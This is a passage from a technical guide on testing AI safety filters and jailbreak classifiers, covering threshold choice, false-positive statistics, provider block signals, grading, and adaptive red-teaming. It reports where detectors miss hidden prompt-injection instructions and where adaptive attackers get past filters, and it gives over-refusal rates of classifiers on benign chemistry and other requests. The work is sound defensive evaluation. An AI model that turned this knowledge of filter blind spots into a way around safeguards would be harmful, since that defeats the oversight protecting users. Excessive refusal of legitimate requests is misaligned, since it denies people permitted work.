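The table below uses invented scores for 200 attacks and 10,000 legitimate requests used to choose the threshold. Each row shows what the filter would flag at one threshold.

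| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Detection rate | Legitimate requests flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 40% | 2 | 0.02% |
| 0.90 | 130 | 65% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 160 | 80% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.60 | 180 | 90% | 200 | 2% |
| 0.40 | 190 | 95% | 500 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 catches 30 more attacks and wrongly flags 40 more legitimate requests. Lowering it from 0.60 to 0.40 catches only 10 more attacks and wrongly flags another 300 requests. A plot of the detection rate against the false positive rate, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, therefore rises steeply and then flattens. Changing the threshold moves the filter along this curve, but raising the curve requires a better classifier.

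Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that the classifier scores a random attack above a random legitimate request. The area here is high, about 0.97, but about 95 percent of it lies at false positive rates above 5 percent, where few products could operate. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, this classifier misses 35 percent of attacks.

### Choosing the threshold and freezing it

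The tester or developer should choose the threshold in this order:

1. State the highest tolerable false positive rate and the kind of legitimate request it applies to.
2. Find the threshold that catches the most attacks within that limit, using only the threshold-setting data.
3. Record the threshold, the classifier version and any other setting that affects the score, and leave them unchanged.
4. Run the held-out set once and report both rates at that threshold.

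With a limit of 0.1 percent, the invented table gives a threshold of 0.90. It helps to convert the limit into a number of requests before agreeing to it. On a service with a million legitimate requests a day, 0.1 percent is 1,000 wrongly flagged requests.

When a system has several classifiers, their thresholds must be chosen together, because a flag from any classifier can block a request. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the researchers tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The classifiers could raise the false positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of benign prompts that look toxic. On single-turn WildChat requests, the false positive rate itself could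 be at most 5 percent.

Fixing the false positive rate also lets testers compare classifiers fairly. Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat before measuring how many recorded attacks got past each one. Otherwise, a classifier could have looked stronger just because it had a lower threshold.

If the held-out result is disappointing, the tester should still report it. The developer can then choose a new threshold, but that result will have influenced the choice, so the next test needs new held-out prompts.

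### How a later choice flatters the filter

Suppose a tester runs 60 held-out attacks and 1,000 legitimate requests at the frozen threshold of 0.90. The filter flags 39 attacks (65 percent) and one legitimate request (0.1 percent). The tester then notices that six more attacks, all disguised versions of the same request, scored between 0.88 and 0.90, and that no legitimate request did. Lowering the threshold to 0.88 would raise the detection rate to 75 percent without flagging any more of the 1,000 legitimate requests.

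A small sample of legitimate requests may not show how much a lower threshold raises the false positive rate. In the threshold-setting data, 30 of the 200 attacks and 40 of the 10,000 legitimate requests scored between 0.80 and 0.90. If those scores are evenly spread, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.88 flags 6 more attacks and 8 more legitimate requests. The detection rate rises only to about 68 percent, while the false positive rate nearly doubles to 0.18 percent. A sample of 1,000 legitimate requests would show no increase in false positives about 45 percent of the time.

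The same problem affects any setting that someone adjusts after seeing the results. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers by averaging their scores. For one comparison, they chose each pair's weights to minimise the attack success rate on the test set, which favours the pairs over single classifiers. The advantage is probably small for the best pair, an activation probe and a small external classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

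Readers should also check what "held out" means in a published result. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the process for varying the training data. These attempts were separate from training, but results on such attempts can still overstate a filter's performance if the same attempts were used to set its threshold.

### Why most flags can be false

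The base rate is the share of all requests that are attacks. It is usually far lower on a live service than in a test, so a flagged request on a live service is less likely to be an attack.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A filter with a 95 percent detection rate flags 95 of the attacks. If its false positive rate is 0.5 percent, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 legitimate requests, so only about 1.9 percent of flagged requests are attacks. If the false positive rate is 0.05 percent, it flags about 500 legitimate requests, and about 16 percent of flagged requests are attacks.

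If b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, the share of flags that are attacks is

bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

Improving the detection rate hardly changes this share. At a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would raise it only from 1.9 to 2.0 percent. Reducing false positives makes a much larger difference because there are far more legitimate requests than attacks.

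A tester can't estimate this share from an ordinary test set. The modest test described earlier has 300 attacks and 900 legitimate requests. With the same 95 percent detection rate and 0.5 percent false positive rate, about 98 percent of its flags would be on attacks, because a quarter of its prompts are attacks. The report should give the two rates separately so that the developer can combine them with an estimate of the live base rate. That estimate will be uncertain, because the developer doesn't know how many attacks the filter missed.

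### How many legitimate requests the test needs

A false positive rate as low as 0.05 percent takes a large sample to confirm. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent requests is

(1 − F)ⁿ.

A claim that the false positive rate is below 0.05 percent, with 95 percent confidence, requires the chance of seeing no false positives to be at most 5 percent when F is 0.0005. That takes 5,990 requests without a single false positive. In general, zero false positives in n requests rules out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level. The 300 live requests in the modest test could therefore support, at best, a claim that the rate is under 1 percent.

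The required sample grows with each false positive. The tester needs about 9,500 requests to support the same claim with one false positive, and about 12,600 with two. The tester should fix the sample size in advance, because adding requests until the result looks good is another way of choosing after seeing the data.

A filter that meets the limit can easily fail the smallest version of this test. If its actual false positive rate is 0.04 percent, it has only a 9 percent chance of getting through 6,000 requests without a false positive. Even at 0.01 percent, the chance is only 55 percent. Developers who expect a rate close to the limit need a much larger sample, which a log-only run on live traffic can provide.

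These calculations assume the requests are independent. Six thousand requests from 50 users provide less information than one request from each of 6,000 users, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. The result also applies only to the kind of traffic sampled.

### Different thresholds for different actions

A false flag does the user no harm if it only creates a log entry but can lose them their account if it leads to a ban, so a developer should set a separate threshold for each action. The following examples use the invented table and a service with a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks.

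Logging can use a low threshold. At 0.40, the filter records 95 of the 100 attacks, along with about 50,000 legitimate requests a day. Those records can help staff find attacks that the blocking threshold missed.

Staff time limits human review. At two minutes per flag, reviewing everything above 0.80 would take about 170 staff hours a day, compared with about 36 for everything above 0.90. A developer with a small team could review everything above 0.90 and a random sample of the lower scores.

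Blocking takes effect immediately and doesn't require staff, so its threshold depends on how harmful the content is and how much inconvenience users will accept. It could be higher or lower than the threshold for review. A developer might block at 0.80 for questions about biological weapons and at 0.95 for milder content.

**Banning** needs the strongest evidence, because false flags accumulate. Someone who sends 1,500 legitimate requests a month has a 78 percent chance of at least one false flag at a threshold of 0.90, and a 19 percent chance of three or more. At 0.95, the chance of three or more falls to about 0.4 percent. These figures again assume that false flags are independent. A toxicologist who asks similar questions every day could collect three flags quickly, so a person should review the account before closing it.

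A tester needs to know which action each recorded flag would have triggered. Otherwise, they could mistake many low-scoring flags for a high blocking rate.

### How a two-stage filter can flag freely at first

A two-stage filter checks every exchange with a classifier that uses little computation and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first threshold has to be low, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. A low threshold is acceptable because a false flag at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user. If the first stage catches 99 percent of attacks and the second flags 95 percent of those it receives, the filter catches about 94 percent. If the first stage catches only 80 percent, even a perfect second stage can't raise the total above 80 percent.

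Cunningham and colleagues followed this logic in an earlier version of their filter. They set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, and the second's to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat when used alone. The first classifier sent only about 10 percent of traffic to the second, but it had to check everything, so it still accounted for about 77 percent of the filter's total compute.

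The final version replaced the first classifier with an activation probe, and fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's escalations end in a refusal. The change reduced the filter's computation from 27.8 to 3.5 percent of that used by the researchers' rebuilt first-generation system.

The second stage combines the probe's score from the first stage, weighted 0.55, with the external classifier's score, weighted 0.45. To freeze this filter, a tester would have to record both thresholds and both weights. Lowering the first threshold alone could change which attacks the filter catches.

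Response length can matter too, because these classifiers score a response repeatedly as the model writes it and stop it if any score exceeds the final threshold. Averaging scores over neighbouring pieces of text reduces the effect of isolated high scores, but a longer response still has more chances to cross the threshold. The data used to set the threshold should therefore include responses about as long as those on the live service.

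### What the Constitutional Classifiers' refusal rates measure

Anthropic's published refusal rates for its Constitutional Classifiers show how much the definition of a rate matters. The best-known figures, 0.38 percent for the first version and 0.05 percent for the 2026 version, measure different things, and the two papers contain several other rates.

| Figure | System | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
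| About 44% | First prototype, used for human red-teaming | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| About 1.74% | Improved classifiers with the prototype's rules | False positive rate on Claude.ai traffic |
| 0.38 points | Improved classifiers for chemical weapons only | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model |
| 0.073% | First-generation design, rebuilt for the 2026 paper | Share of live queries refused |
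| 0.05% | Final 2026 design | Share of live queries refused |

The 0.38 figure comes from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It represents a net increase of 19 refused conversations, so chance alone could move it by nearly 0.2 percentage points in either direction. Even with no false positives, a sample of that size would have been too small to support a claim of a false-positive rate under 0.05 percent.

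The 0.05 figure comes from what Cunningham and colleagues call a shadow deployment, in effect a log-only run on live traffic. It is the share of all Claude Sonnet 4.5 queries from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 that the filter would have refused. The earlier figure counts conversations, each of which can contain many queries. The 0.05 figure also doesn't measure an increase over an unguarded model.

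Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and as an 87 percent drop from the original classifiers. The rate also counts refused attacks, so the description doesn't understate the inconvenience to users. But the 87 percent figure comes from comparing two different measurements. The drop is about 32 percent when measured against the researchers' own rebuild of the first-generation design, which refused 0.073 percent of live queries. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the two systems guarded different Claude models.

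Two intermediate designs in the 2026 paper had lower refusal rates than the final one, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent. But the final design cost less, and red-teamers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in it per query. Choosing by refusal rate alone would have meant picking the wrong design for Anthropic's purpose.

In the first paper, the prototype that resisted thousands of hours of human red-teaming also refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic. The later classifiers, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, did well on automated tests, but the red-teamers had not attacked them. These results therefore do not show that one system achieved both the prototype's resistance and the later classifiers' low refusal rate.

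### Thresholds on other legitimate text

A threshold that produces one false positive rate on one set of requests may produce a very different rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues set their rebuilt first-generation system and a newer one to the same 0.1 percent refusal rate on WildChat. On live traffic, both refused less than that, but the older system's rate was nearly twice the newer one's (0.073 percent versus 0.038 percent). A probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, although all had the same rate on WildChat.

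Error rates can be much higher on specialised requests. The chemical-weapons classifiers with the 0.38-point increase wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26 percent of those from GPQA, a much harder set. The GPQA figure reflects the classifiers' difficulty with advanced chemistry more than their performance in everyday use. On 1,000 real WildChat conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6 percent and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent, about nine times the increase on general Claude.ai traffic.

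Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar problem with the thresholds in their seven-safeguard stack. They set each adjustable safeguard to block 1 percent of 805 general instructions. At that setting, a probe on a middle layer of the model blocked 26 percent of the benign prompts in their main benchmark and 15 percent of a sample from OR-Bench. A probe on an early layer blocked 7 percent and 1 percent, respectively.

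Both sets contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so some increase is expected, but that resemblance can't explain all of it. The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Its scores evidently depended partly on the kind of text, so a threshold set on one kind can't be expected to hold for another.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar attacks

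Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested how prompt-injection detectors perform when both the attacks and the legitimate text change. The detectors included one from Protect AI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. For each, he set the threshold to flag 1 percent of 399 harmless prompts, froze it and applied it to other datasets. He did the same with Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose open model that he asked to judge whether each input contained an injection.

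| Detector | Harmless prompts used to set the threshold | Harmless prompts from a jailbreak dataset | Ordinary emails and tables | Harmless prompts with suspicious words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 1.0% | 1.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 1.0% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 1.0% | 19.6% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 1.0% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

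The table shows how often each detector wrongly flagged harmless text. With only 399 prompts, the 1 percent setting depends on about four high scores, and the true rate for such prompts could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.5 percent. But this uncertainty is far too small to explain rates of 15 or 40 percent.

The share of attacks missed by the three dedicated detectors varied even more, from 1 to 97 percent. They missed only 1 to 14 percent of jailbreaks, but 69, 69 and 97 percent of instructions hidden in documents to change the model's task, for example by making it reply in code. The thresholds were poor even before the attacks changed, since the detectors missed 53 to 84 percent of attacks from the original source.

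These misses included attacks that worked. When Biswas sent the hidden instructions to two open models, about two in five succeeded, and he found no clear difference in success rate between missed and detected attacks.

His main claim is that the detectors were almost certain when they were wrong. If a detector's score is read as the probability of an attack, the missed attacks received an average probability of 1 percent or less. For the three dedicated detectors, this follows largely from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so these detectors had to give it a probability of less than 3 percent. The finding is still a good reason not to treat a low score as proof of safety, but it is weaker evidence of a special kind of overconfidence than it seems.

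Biswas also shows that a common measure of calibration, the average gap between a detector's scores and the actual frequency of attacks, can hide this problem. When attacks are rare, even a nearly useless score can look well calibrated. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on one set of hidden instructions, the gap was only 0.062. But only 60 of the set's 838 inputs were attacks, so a detector that gave every input a score of zero would have had a gap of just 0.072. On the attacks alone, Prompt-Guard-2's gap was 0.907.

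### Testing a threshold and advising on a better one

To test a deployed filter, the tester keeps its threshold unchanged and runs the held-out attacks and legitimate requests through it. The tester needs only the filter's flags for this, and the result is a single point on the curve. Even if the developer chose a bad threshold, changing it would mean testing a different product from the one people use.

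A tester who wants to recommend a better threshold needs results across a range of thresholds. The easiest way to get them is to record numerical scores in a log-only run and calculate the rates at each possible threshold afterwards. If the developer won't share scores, the tester can ask for repeated runs at several thresholds. The tester should base the recommendation on the threshold-setting data and confirm it on a fresh held-out set.

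The range of results also shows whether a new threshold could help. At its frozen threshold, Biswas's Qwen judge missed 80.5 percent of the hidden instructions meant to change the model's task and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of ordinary documents, below the 1 percent limit. But the area under its curve was 0.909, so it usually scored the attacks above ordinary documents. A lower threshold would probably have caught more attacks without exceeding the limit, although the area alone doesn't show how many.

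The Protect AI detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.424 on the same attacks, which is worse than guessing. With a lower threshold, it would have flagged harmless documents at least as readily as attacks. It needs to be retrained or replaced for this kind of input.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe had a threshold of −5.2, but the highest score among 300 attacked prompts was −10.5. Catching even one of them would have required a much lower threshold, and at −5.2 the probe was already blocking 26 percent of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

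A recommendation should include the detection rate for each kind of attack and the false positive rate for each kind of legitimate request at every threshold considered, so that the developer can see who a change would hurt. In the invented table, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the overall false positive rate by 0.4 percentage points. If all the additional false flags fell on a group that sends 2 percent of legitimate requests, that group's false positive rate would rise by 20 points.

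## Recording outcomes and grading responses

Running the test sets at the frozen threshold produces a log of answers, refusal notices and error messages. To calculate rates from this log, the tester has to establish what happened to each attempt and whether any returned text was harmful. Software can usually work out what happened from the provider's records, but a grader (a person or model that reads the responses after the run) has to judge whether the text was harmful.

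### Eight outcome codes

Each attempt gets exactly one of the codes below. A "block marker" is whatever the provider returns to report a filter's decision, such as a stop reason or an error code.

| Code | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked at input | A filter stopped the prompt before the model wrote anything | Block marker, no text, and no output tokens (the units in which providers count text) |
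| Refused by the model | The model declined in its own words | Ordinary text and a normal stop reason |
| Answered harmlessly | The response arrived, and the grader found it harmless | Ordinary text, a normal stop reason and the grade |
| Cut off midway | A filter stopped the response after part of it had reached the tester | Partial text followed by a block marker |
| Blocked at output | A filter withheld the whole response | Block marker and no text, but some output tokens |
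| Delivered harmful | The response arrived, and the grader found it harmful | Ordinary text, a normal stop reason and the grade |
| Rerouted to another model | Another model wrote some or all of the reply | The record names a model that the tester did not request |
| Technical error | A fault prevented a result | Time-out, rate limit or server error, with no block marker |

The tester codes an attempt as "rerouted" whenever another model wrote any of the text, even if that model was finishing an answer that a filter had cut off. A response that stops at its length limit does not count as cut off, because no filter stopped it, so the tester grades it like any other.

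Harmful text can reach the tester under three of these codes: "delivered harmful", "cut off midway" and "rerouted". Attempts that were cut off or rerouted therefore need a grade as well as a code, and those graded harmful count toward the whole system's attack success rate. In a log-only run, the tester records the flag in a separate column.

### What provider interfaces return

The same error code can mean different things on different services. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a blocked prompt as an HTTP 400 error, a web code for a faulty request. Anthropic's API returns a classifier's block as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* reserves 400 codes for requests that fail input or copyright checks. Google's *Safety settings* gives a 400 error for both blocked prompts and blocked responses. Google Cloud's *Safety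 and content filters* describes a more informative interface to the same family of models, with a separate field for blocked prompts.

| Interface | When a filter blocks the prompt | When a filter blocks the response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop reason "refusal", no output tokens | Stop reason "refusal" after some output |
| Microsoft | HTTP 400 error with the code "content_filter" | Finish reason "content_filter" |
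| Google, Gemini API | HTTP 400 error | HTTP 400 error |
| Google Cloud | A block reason in the prompt feedback | No content, a finish reason and no prompt feedback |

If the evidence fits two outcome codes, as the status code on the Gemini API does, the tester should record "blocked at input or output" rather than guess. A developer can often tell which one applies by matching the request identifiers with its own logs.

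Anthropic marks a refused request in a batch job as "succeeded", so a script that checks only that status will miss every block. An empty reply is not necessarily a block. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude sometimes ends its turn without writing anything, typically after a tool has returned a result. Such a reply has the normal stop reason.

The model's own refusals are harder to identify than a classifier's blocks. Anthropic's page on streaming lists them as ordinary text, but according to the June 2026 guide by Bricken and colleagues, they return the same stop reason as a classifier's block. A tester should inspect some raw responses from the version under test before relying on either description. If refusals arrive as text, someone has to read the responses to identify them, because a search for typical refusal phrases also catches vague answers.

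Some notices give testers very little information. OpenAI lists messages such as "This content can't be shown" for certain requests about cybersecurity or biology, and the message can depend on recent account activity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns API customers that their access may be temporarily limited while OpenAI reviews suspicious activity. A series of identical failures may therefore be caused by the account rather than the prompts. To check, the tester can send a known harmless prompt in a new conversation about every 20 attempts. If that prompt also fails, the tester needs to repeat all attempts since the last successful check once the account works again.

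Anthropic warns that once a turn in a conversation triggers a refusal, later turns will also be refused until the customer removes or rephrases that turn. A script that continues for ten more turns without doing either could record a single block as eleven.

### Replies from another model

According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the classifiers in Codex, its coding agent, send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the switch appears in a notice to the user and in the model field of the response logs. After repeated flags, Codex may reroute every request from the account, in which case GPT-5.2 would answer all later prompts in the test, including harmless ones.

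A tester who wants to measure Anthropic's classifiers should leave automatic fallback off, then test the product's usual fallback setting in a separate run. In that second run, the script should check each reply's usage record.

A single reply can also contain text from two models. With streaming, where the user receives text as the model writes it, the substitute continues from where the classifier stopped the original model. A marker in the response shows where the switch happened, and the tester should attribute only the text before it to the model under test. Without streaming, Anthropic discards the unfinished text and the substitute starts over, although the usage record still lists the discarded output tokens. The same attack might therefore deliver harmful text in one mode and none in the other, so the log should record which mode the tester used.

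If the substitute is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the service returns the original refusal. A script that sends prompts too quickly could therefore record refusals where an ordinary user would have received an answer from the substitute.

### How evaluation software records blocks

Evaluation software can hide these distinctions even when the provider reports them. Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records a classifier's refusal as "content_filter" and by default passes the attempt on for scoring. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* notes that a blocked attempt typically scores zero, the same as a failure at the task. This makes a blocked model look incapable in a test of hacking ability. In a jailbreak test, the zero is correct because the attack failed, but it doesn't show what stopped the attack.

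Inspect has an option that turns refusals into errors. By default, the first such error stops the whole evaluation, so the tester also has to set Inspect to continue after errors. If the analysis then excludes attempts that ended in errors, the results will omit the blocks.

Some of Inspect's agents retry after a refusal. One retries up to three times by default, so a single recorded answer may come after three blocked attempts. The tester should turn retries off or count each one as a separate attempt.

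When another model answers, Inspect records both the requested model and the one that replied. According to Inspect's documentation, Anthropic's API does not then report which category of classifier declined the request. But Anthropic's current page shows that category in the handoff marker, so a tester who needs it can look in the raw response.

A default Inspect run on Microsoft's Azure service can't show how much harmful text a streaming user would receive. UK AISI's *Model Providers* explains that Inspect does not automatically stream chat requests to Azure, because streaming would lose the details of why a filter stopped the response. Microsoft usually returns no text when it filters a response that isn't streamed, but streaming users receive each segment until the filter intervenes.

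Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* documents an option in another software library that turns any filtered response into an error, even if the response contains partial text. This is convenient for ordinary applications, but a test script that saves only the error message loses the record of what reached the user. Testers should save the raw response, and each streamed segment as it arrives, before any other software processes it.

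### How coding mistakes change the result

The earlier example with 1,000 attack prompts shows the effects most clearly. With both filters on, the input filter blocked 800 prompts, the output filter stopped 90 harmful responses, and another 30 reached the attacker. The last three rows of the table add invented details.

| Mistake | What the tester reports | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| The script logs the 800 input blocks as errors and drops them | 15% attack success | 3% |
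| 100 random attempts time out, and the script counts them as input blocks | 82% detection by the input filter | 80% |
| 20 of the 90 stopped responses had already delivered harmful text, and the tester ignores it | 3% attack success | 5% |
| A substitute answers the 800 flagged prompts, 10 of them harmfully, and the tester credits its replies to the original model | 4% harmful answers from the original model | 30%, from a filter-off run |

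Excluding blocked prompts from the results makes the system look five times worse, because only the 200 prompts that passed the input filter are counted. This mistake is likely when the service reports blocked prompts as HTTP errors, especially if the script automatically discards all errors.

Counting time-outs as blocks makes little difference here, because the filter already catches most of the attacks, but it would give a filter that caught nothing an apparent detection rate of 10 percent. Testers should leave real technical errors out of the rates, repeat those attempts, and report how many never produced a result. If certain kinds of attack time out more often, perhaps because their prompts are long, dropping the timed-out attempts changes the mix of attacks in the test set.

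When a filter cuts off a response, the tester should grade the part that arrived. Anthropic advises developers to discard partial output after a refusal, but an attacker has no reason to do so. Grading the complete response, including the text the filter withheld, instead shows what the model would have written without the filter. The tester can record both grades if the developer supplies the missing text.

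With the substitute, 40 harmful responses reach the attacker, so the attack success rate of the whole system is 4 percent. But we can learn almost nothing about the original model from this figure, because that model never answered the 800 flagged prompts.

A fault in the filter can also let a response through. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the service returns the answer unfiltered, with an error message in the filtering details. The tester should grade that answer and count it towards the attack success rate, because a real user would have received it. But they should exclude the attempt from the filter's detection rate, because the filter returned no result.

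### Why the classifier cannot grade its own results

The output filter in the example missed 30 harmful responses because its classifier scored them below the threshold. If the tester then uses the same classifier and threshold as the grader, all 30 score below the threshold again, so the grader labels them harmless and the reported attack success rate is zero. In a log-only run, this grader would also label every flagged response harmful. The filter would appear to have no misses and no false alarms, however bad the classifier was.

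A grader that shares the classifier's underlying model or was trained on the same labelled examples causes a milder version of the same problem. If the grader recognises only 6 of the 30 harmful responses, the reported rate is 0.6 percent instead of 3 percent. The tester should also avoid using the model under test as the grader, because it may overlook the same harm when grading a response as it did when writing it.

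For this reason, testers should check default settings. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT*, a set of 324 harmful requests, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its default grader. That may be a reasonable choice for testing another company's system, but a tester of an OpenAI product should choose a different grader.

Using a grader from another company makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't guarantee correct grades. Alotaibi and Ahmed used one automated grader for their main results and compared it with another from a different developer. On three samples of 120 responses, the two graders agreed about 79, 78 and 87 percent of the time. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was only fair to moderate.

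Their main grader was also inconsistent. When they gave it the same material twice, its verdict on whether the response was harmful changed in 4.7 percent of pairs, even with the randomness setting at zero. They therefore graded each distinct response five times and applied the majority verdict to every copy of it. This much noise could easily explain differences of one or two percentage points between the weaker safeguards, but not the difference between 3 percent attack success with the guard model and 74 percent with no safeguards.

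### Blind grading and human checks

A grader who knows that a filter flagged a response may look harder for harm in it. Graders should see the request and the response, but not the flag, the classifier's score, the configuration or another grader's verdict. The tester should remove model names and handoff markers from the text and mix responses from all configurations in random order. The same rules apply to automated graders, whose instructions might otherwise reveal the filter's decision.

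People should then check a sample of the grades. Alotaibi and Ahmed had one annotator, who was also an author, read 618 responses blind. These included 341 on which the automated grader's five verdicts split and 80 chosen at random from those on which all five agreed. The annotator agreed with the majority verdict on 56 percent of the split cases, which was no better than chance, and with the verdict on 79 percent of the unanimous cases. Five identical verdicts show only that the grader is consistent, and a human check limited to the split cases would have missed the disagreements on unanimous ones.

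The annotator labelled 494 of the 618 responses harmful, while the automated graders labelled 402 harmful. Using the human labels raised the measured attack success rate by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard. One person's judgement is an imperfect standard, although the annotator gave the same label 93 percent of the time when rereading 124 responses later. A second annotator would have shown whether another informed reader agreed about which responses were harmful.

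A sample can also correct the overall rate if it covers both of the grader's labels. Suppose the grader reads 1,000 responses from a log-only run and labels 260 harmful and 740 harmless. People read 50 from each group, chosen at random. They confirm 48 of the 50 harmful labels but find 3 harmful responses among the 50 that the grader considered harmless. The estimated number of harmful responses is

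260 × 48/50 + 740 × 3/50 = 294,

or 29.4 percent instead of 26 percent. Reading only the responses that the grader labelled harmful would have lowered the estimate to 25 percent, because it would have corrected the false alarms but not the misses. The adjustment is rough, since it depends heavily on the three harmful responses in the second group. A sample that deliberately contains more difficult cases, like Alotaibi and Ahmed's, cannot be scaled up in this way without accounting for how the researchers chose it.

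The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also developed a statistical framework for assessing how reliable automated graders are, which it lists in *Updates on AISI's work*.

### Separate scores for the request and the response

A single label can mix up how harmful the request was with how much the response would help someone cause harm. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI separates the two judgements. Graders score the request from the prompt alone, before they read the response, because the same prompt can look more or less malicious depending on how dangerous the answer is.

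The response score depends on how much work the answer leaves undone. An explanation leaves both the programming and the choice of a victim to the attacker, whereas finished code leaves only the choice of a victim. Graders consider the whole conversation because an attacker may split a job into harmless-looking pieces. If three partial answers add up to a working tool, graders score them as if the system had provided the complete tool in one response.

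The two scores together determine the severity. The more harmful the request, the less the model has to provide before Scale counts the result as a failure. If the request names a victim, the model fails as soon as it describes a method. Providing a working scanner for security weaknesses is a medium-severity finding if the user asked to check their own code, but critical if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request is also a failure.

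This is a sensible way to rank findings, but the severity partly depends on what the user claims. Scale's graders ignore cover stories and score what the prompt asks for. Even so, an attacker who leaves out the victim's name and asks about "my own code" may get the same scanner with a lower severity rating. The scanner is equally useful to an attacker either way, so a tester should publish the response score as well as the combined severity.

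Scoring requests and responses separately is particularly useful when filters are part of the test. In a filter-on run, an attempt blocked at input has no response to grade, so the request score is the only evidence of whether the flag was justified. In a log-only run, the tester can find harmful requests that the filter correctly flagged but the model answered harmlessly. Those flags belong in outcome B of the earlier table, but they are not false positives.

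### When the grader refuses to grade

An automated grader trained to avoid harmful content may refuse to grade a response that contains it. Safety classifiers run by the grader's provider may also block the response before it reaches the grader. The tester should record either event as an abstention. If the grading service can fall back to another model, the tester should also log which model produced each grade and record these switches separately from any in the system under test.

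In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the main grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, or 3 percent, but these refusals were concentrated where attacks had succeeded. The main attack produced 197 of the 240 responses, and a second grader from another developer judged 152 of those 197 harmful. None of the 240 was a refusal by the model under test, and they were about as long as the responses the main grader did judge.

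Counting abstentions as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points in every setup except the one with the guard model. With no safeguards, for example, the grader abstained on 28 of 300 attempts, and the rate would have fallen from 74 to 66 percent. The guard model had no abstentions under this attack because it blocked almost everything before a response reached the grader. The error would therefore also have made weak safeguards look better in comparisons with stronger ones.

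Dropping the abstentions does not solve the problem, because they are not a random sample of the attempts. Sending them to a second grader helps, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, but their human annotator agreed with that grader on only 77 percent of the 197 cases. People should settle the remaining cases whenever there are few enough to read.

Suppose the grader in the 1,000-prompt example labels 18 of the delivered responses harmful and abstains on 12. The attack success rate is 1.8 percent if none of the 12 is harmful and 3.0 percent if all of them are. The tester should report a range of 1.8 to 3.0 percent until people have read the 12 responses. This range accounts only for the missing grades, so it does not replace a confidence interval, which accounts for the limited number of prompts.

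## Testing against attackers who adapt, and retesting after repairs

A list of attack prompts written before a test contains only attacks its writers already knew about. Real attackers who meet a refusal try something else, so a filter can block every prompt on the list and still fail against someone who adapts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Vicuna. A fixed attack, reused unchanged for every harmful request, succeeded 32 percent of the time with no safeguard and never succeeded against a filter for improbable text. An automated attacker that could adjust its prompts to the filter succeeded 74 percent of the time with no safeguard and 72 percent of the time against the filter.

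Fixed lists are still worth keeping because they are easy to rerun and allow an exact comparison between two versions of a filter. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit their classifiers to a limited set of cases. They also recommend regular red-teaming by people.

### What an adaptive test has to specify

In an adaptive test, the tester has a goal instead of a list and changes the attack in response to what the defence does. If nobody gets through, the filter may be strong, or the testers may have been unskilled, rushed or poorly informed. The plan should therefore state these conditions before the test starts:

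- the testers' skill at attacking models and their knowledge of the harmful subject
- the time each tester has
- the number of attempts each tester may make, including retries and automated attempts
- what the testers know about the filter
- the feedback they get after each attempt, which could be anything from a bare refusal to a grade
- the criterion for success

AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* offers a step-by-step plan for assessing safeguards and a template that developers can use.

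Testers should specify how many harmful requests an attack must get answered to count as a success, whether a single strategy has to work for all of them, and how much detail counts as an answer. Detail matters because an attack that gets past a filter may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent of GPQA's hardest science questions correctly under normal conditions, but 32.3 percent under one kind of attack and 49 percent under another.

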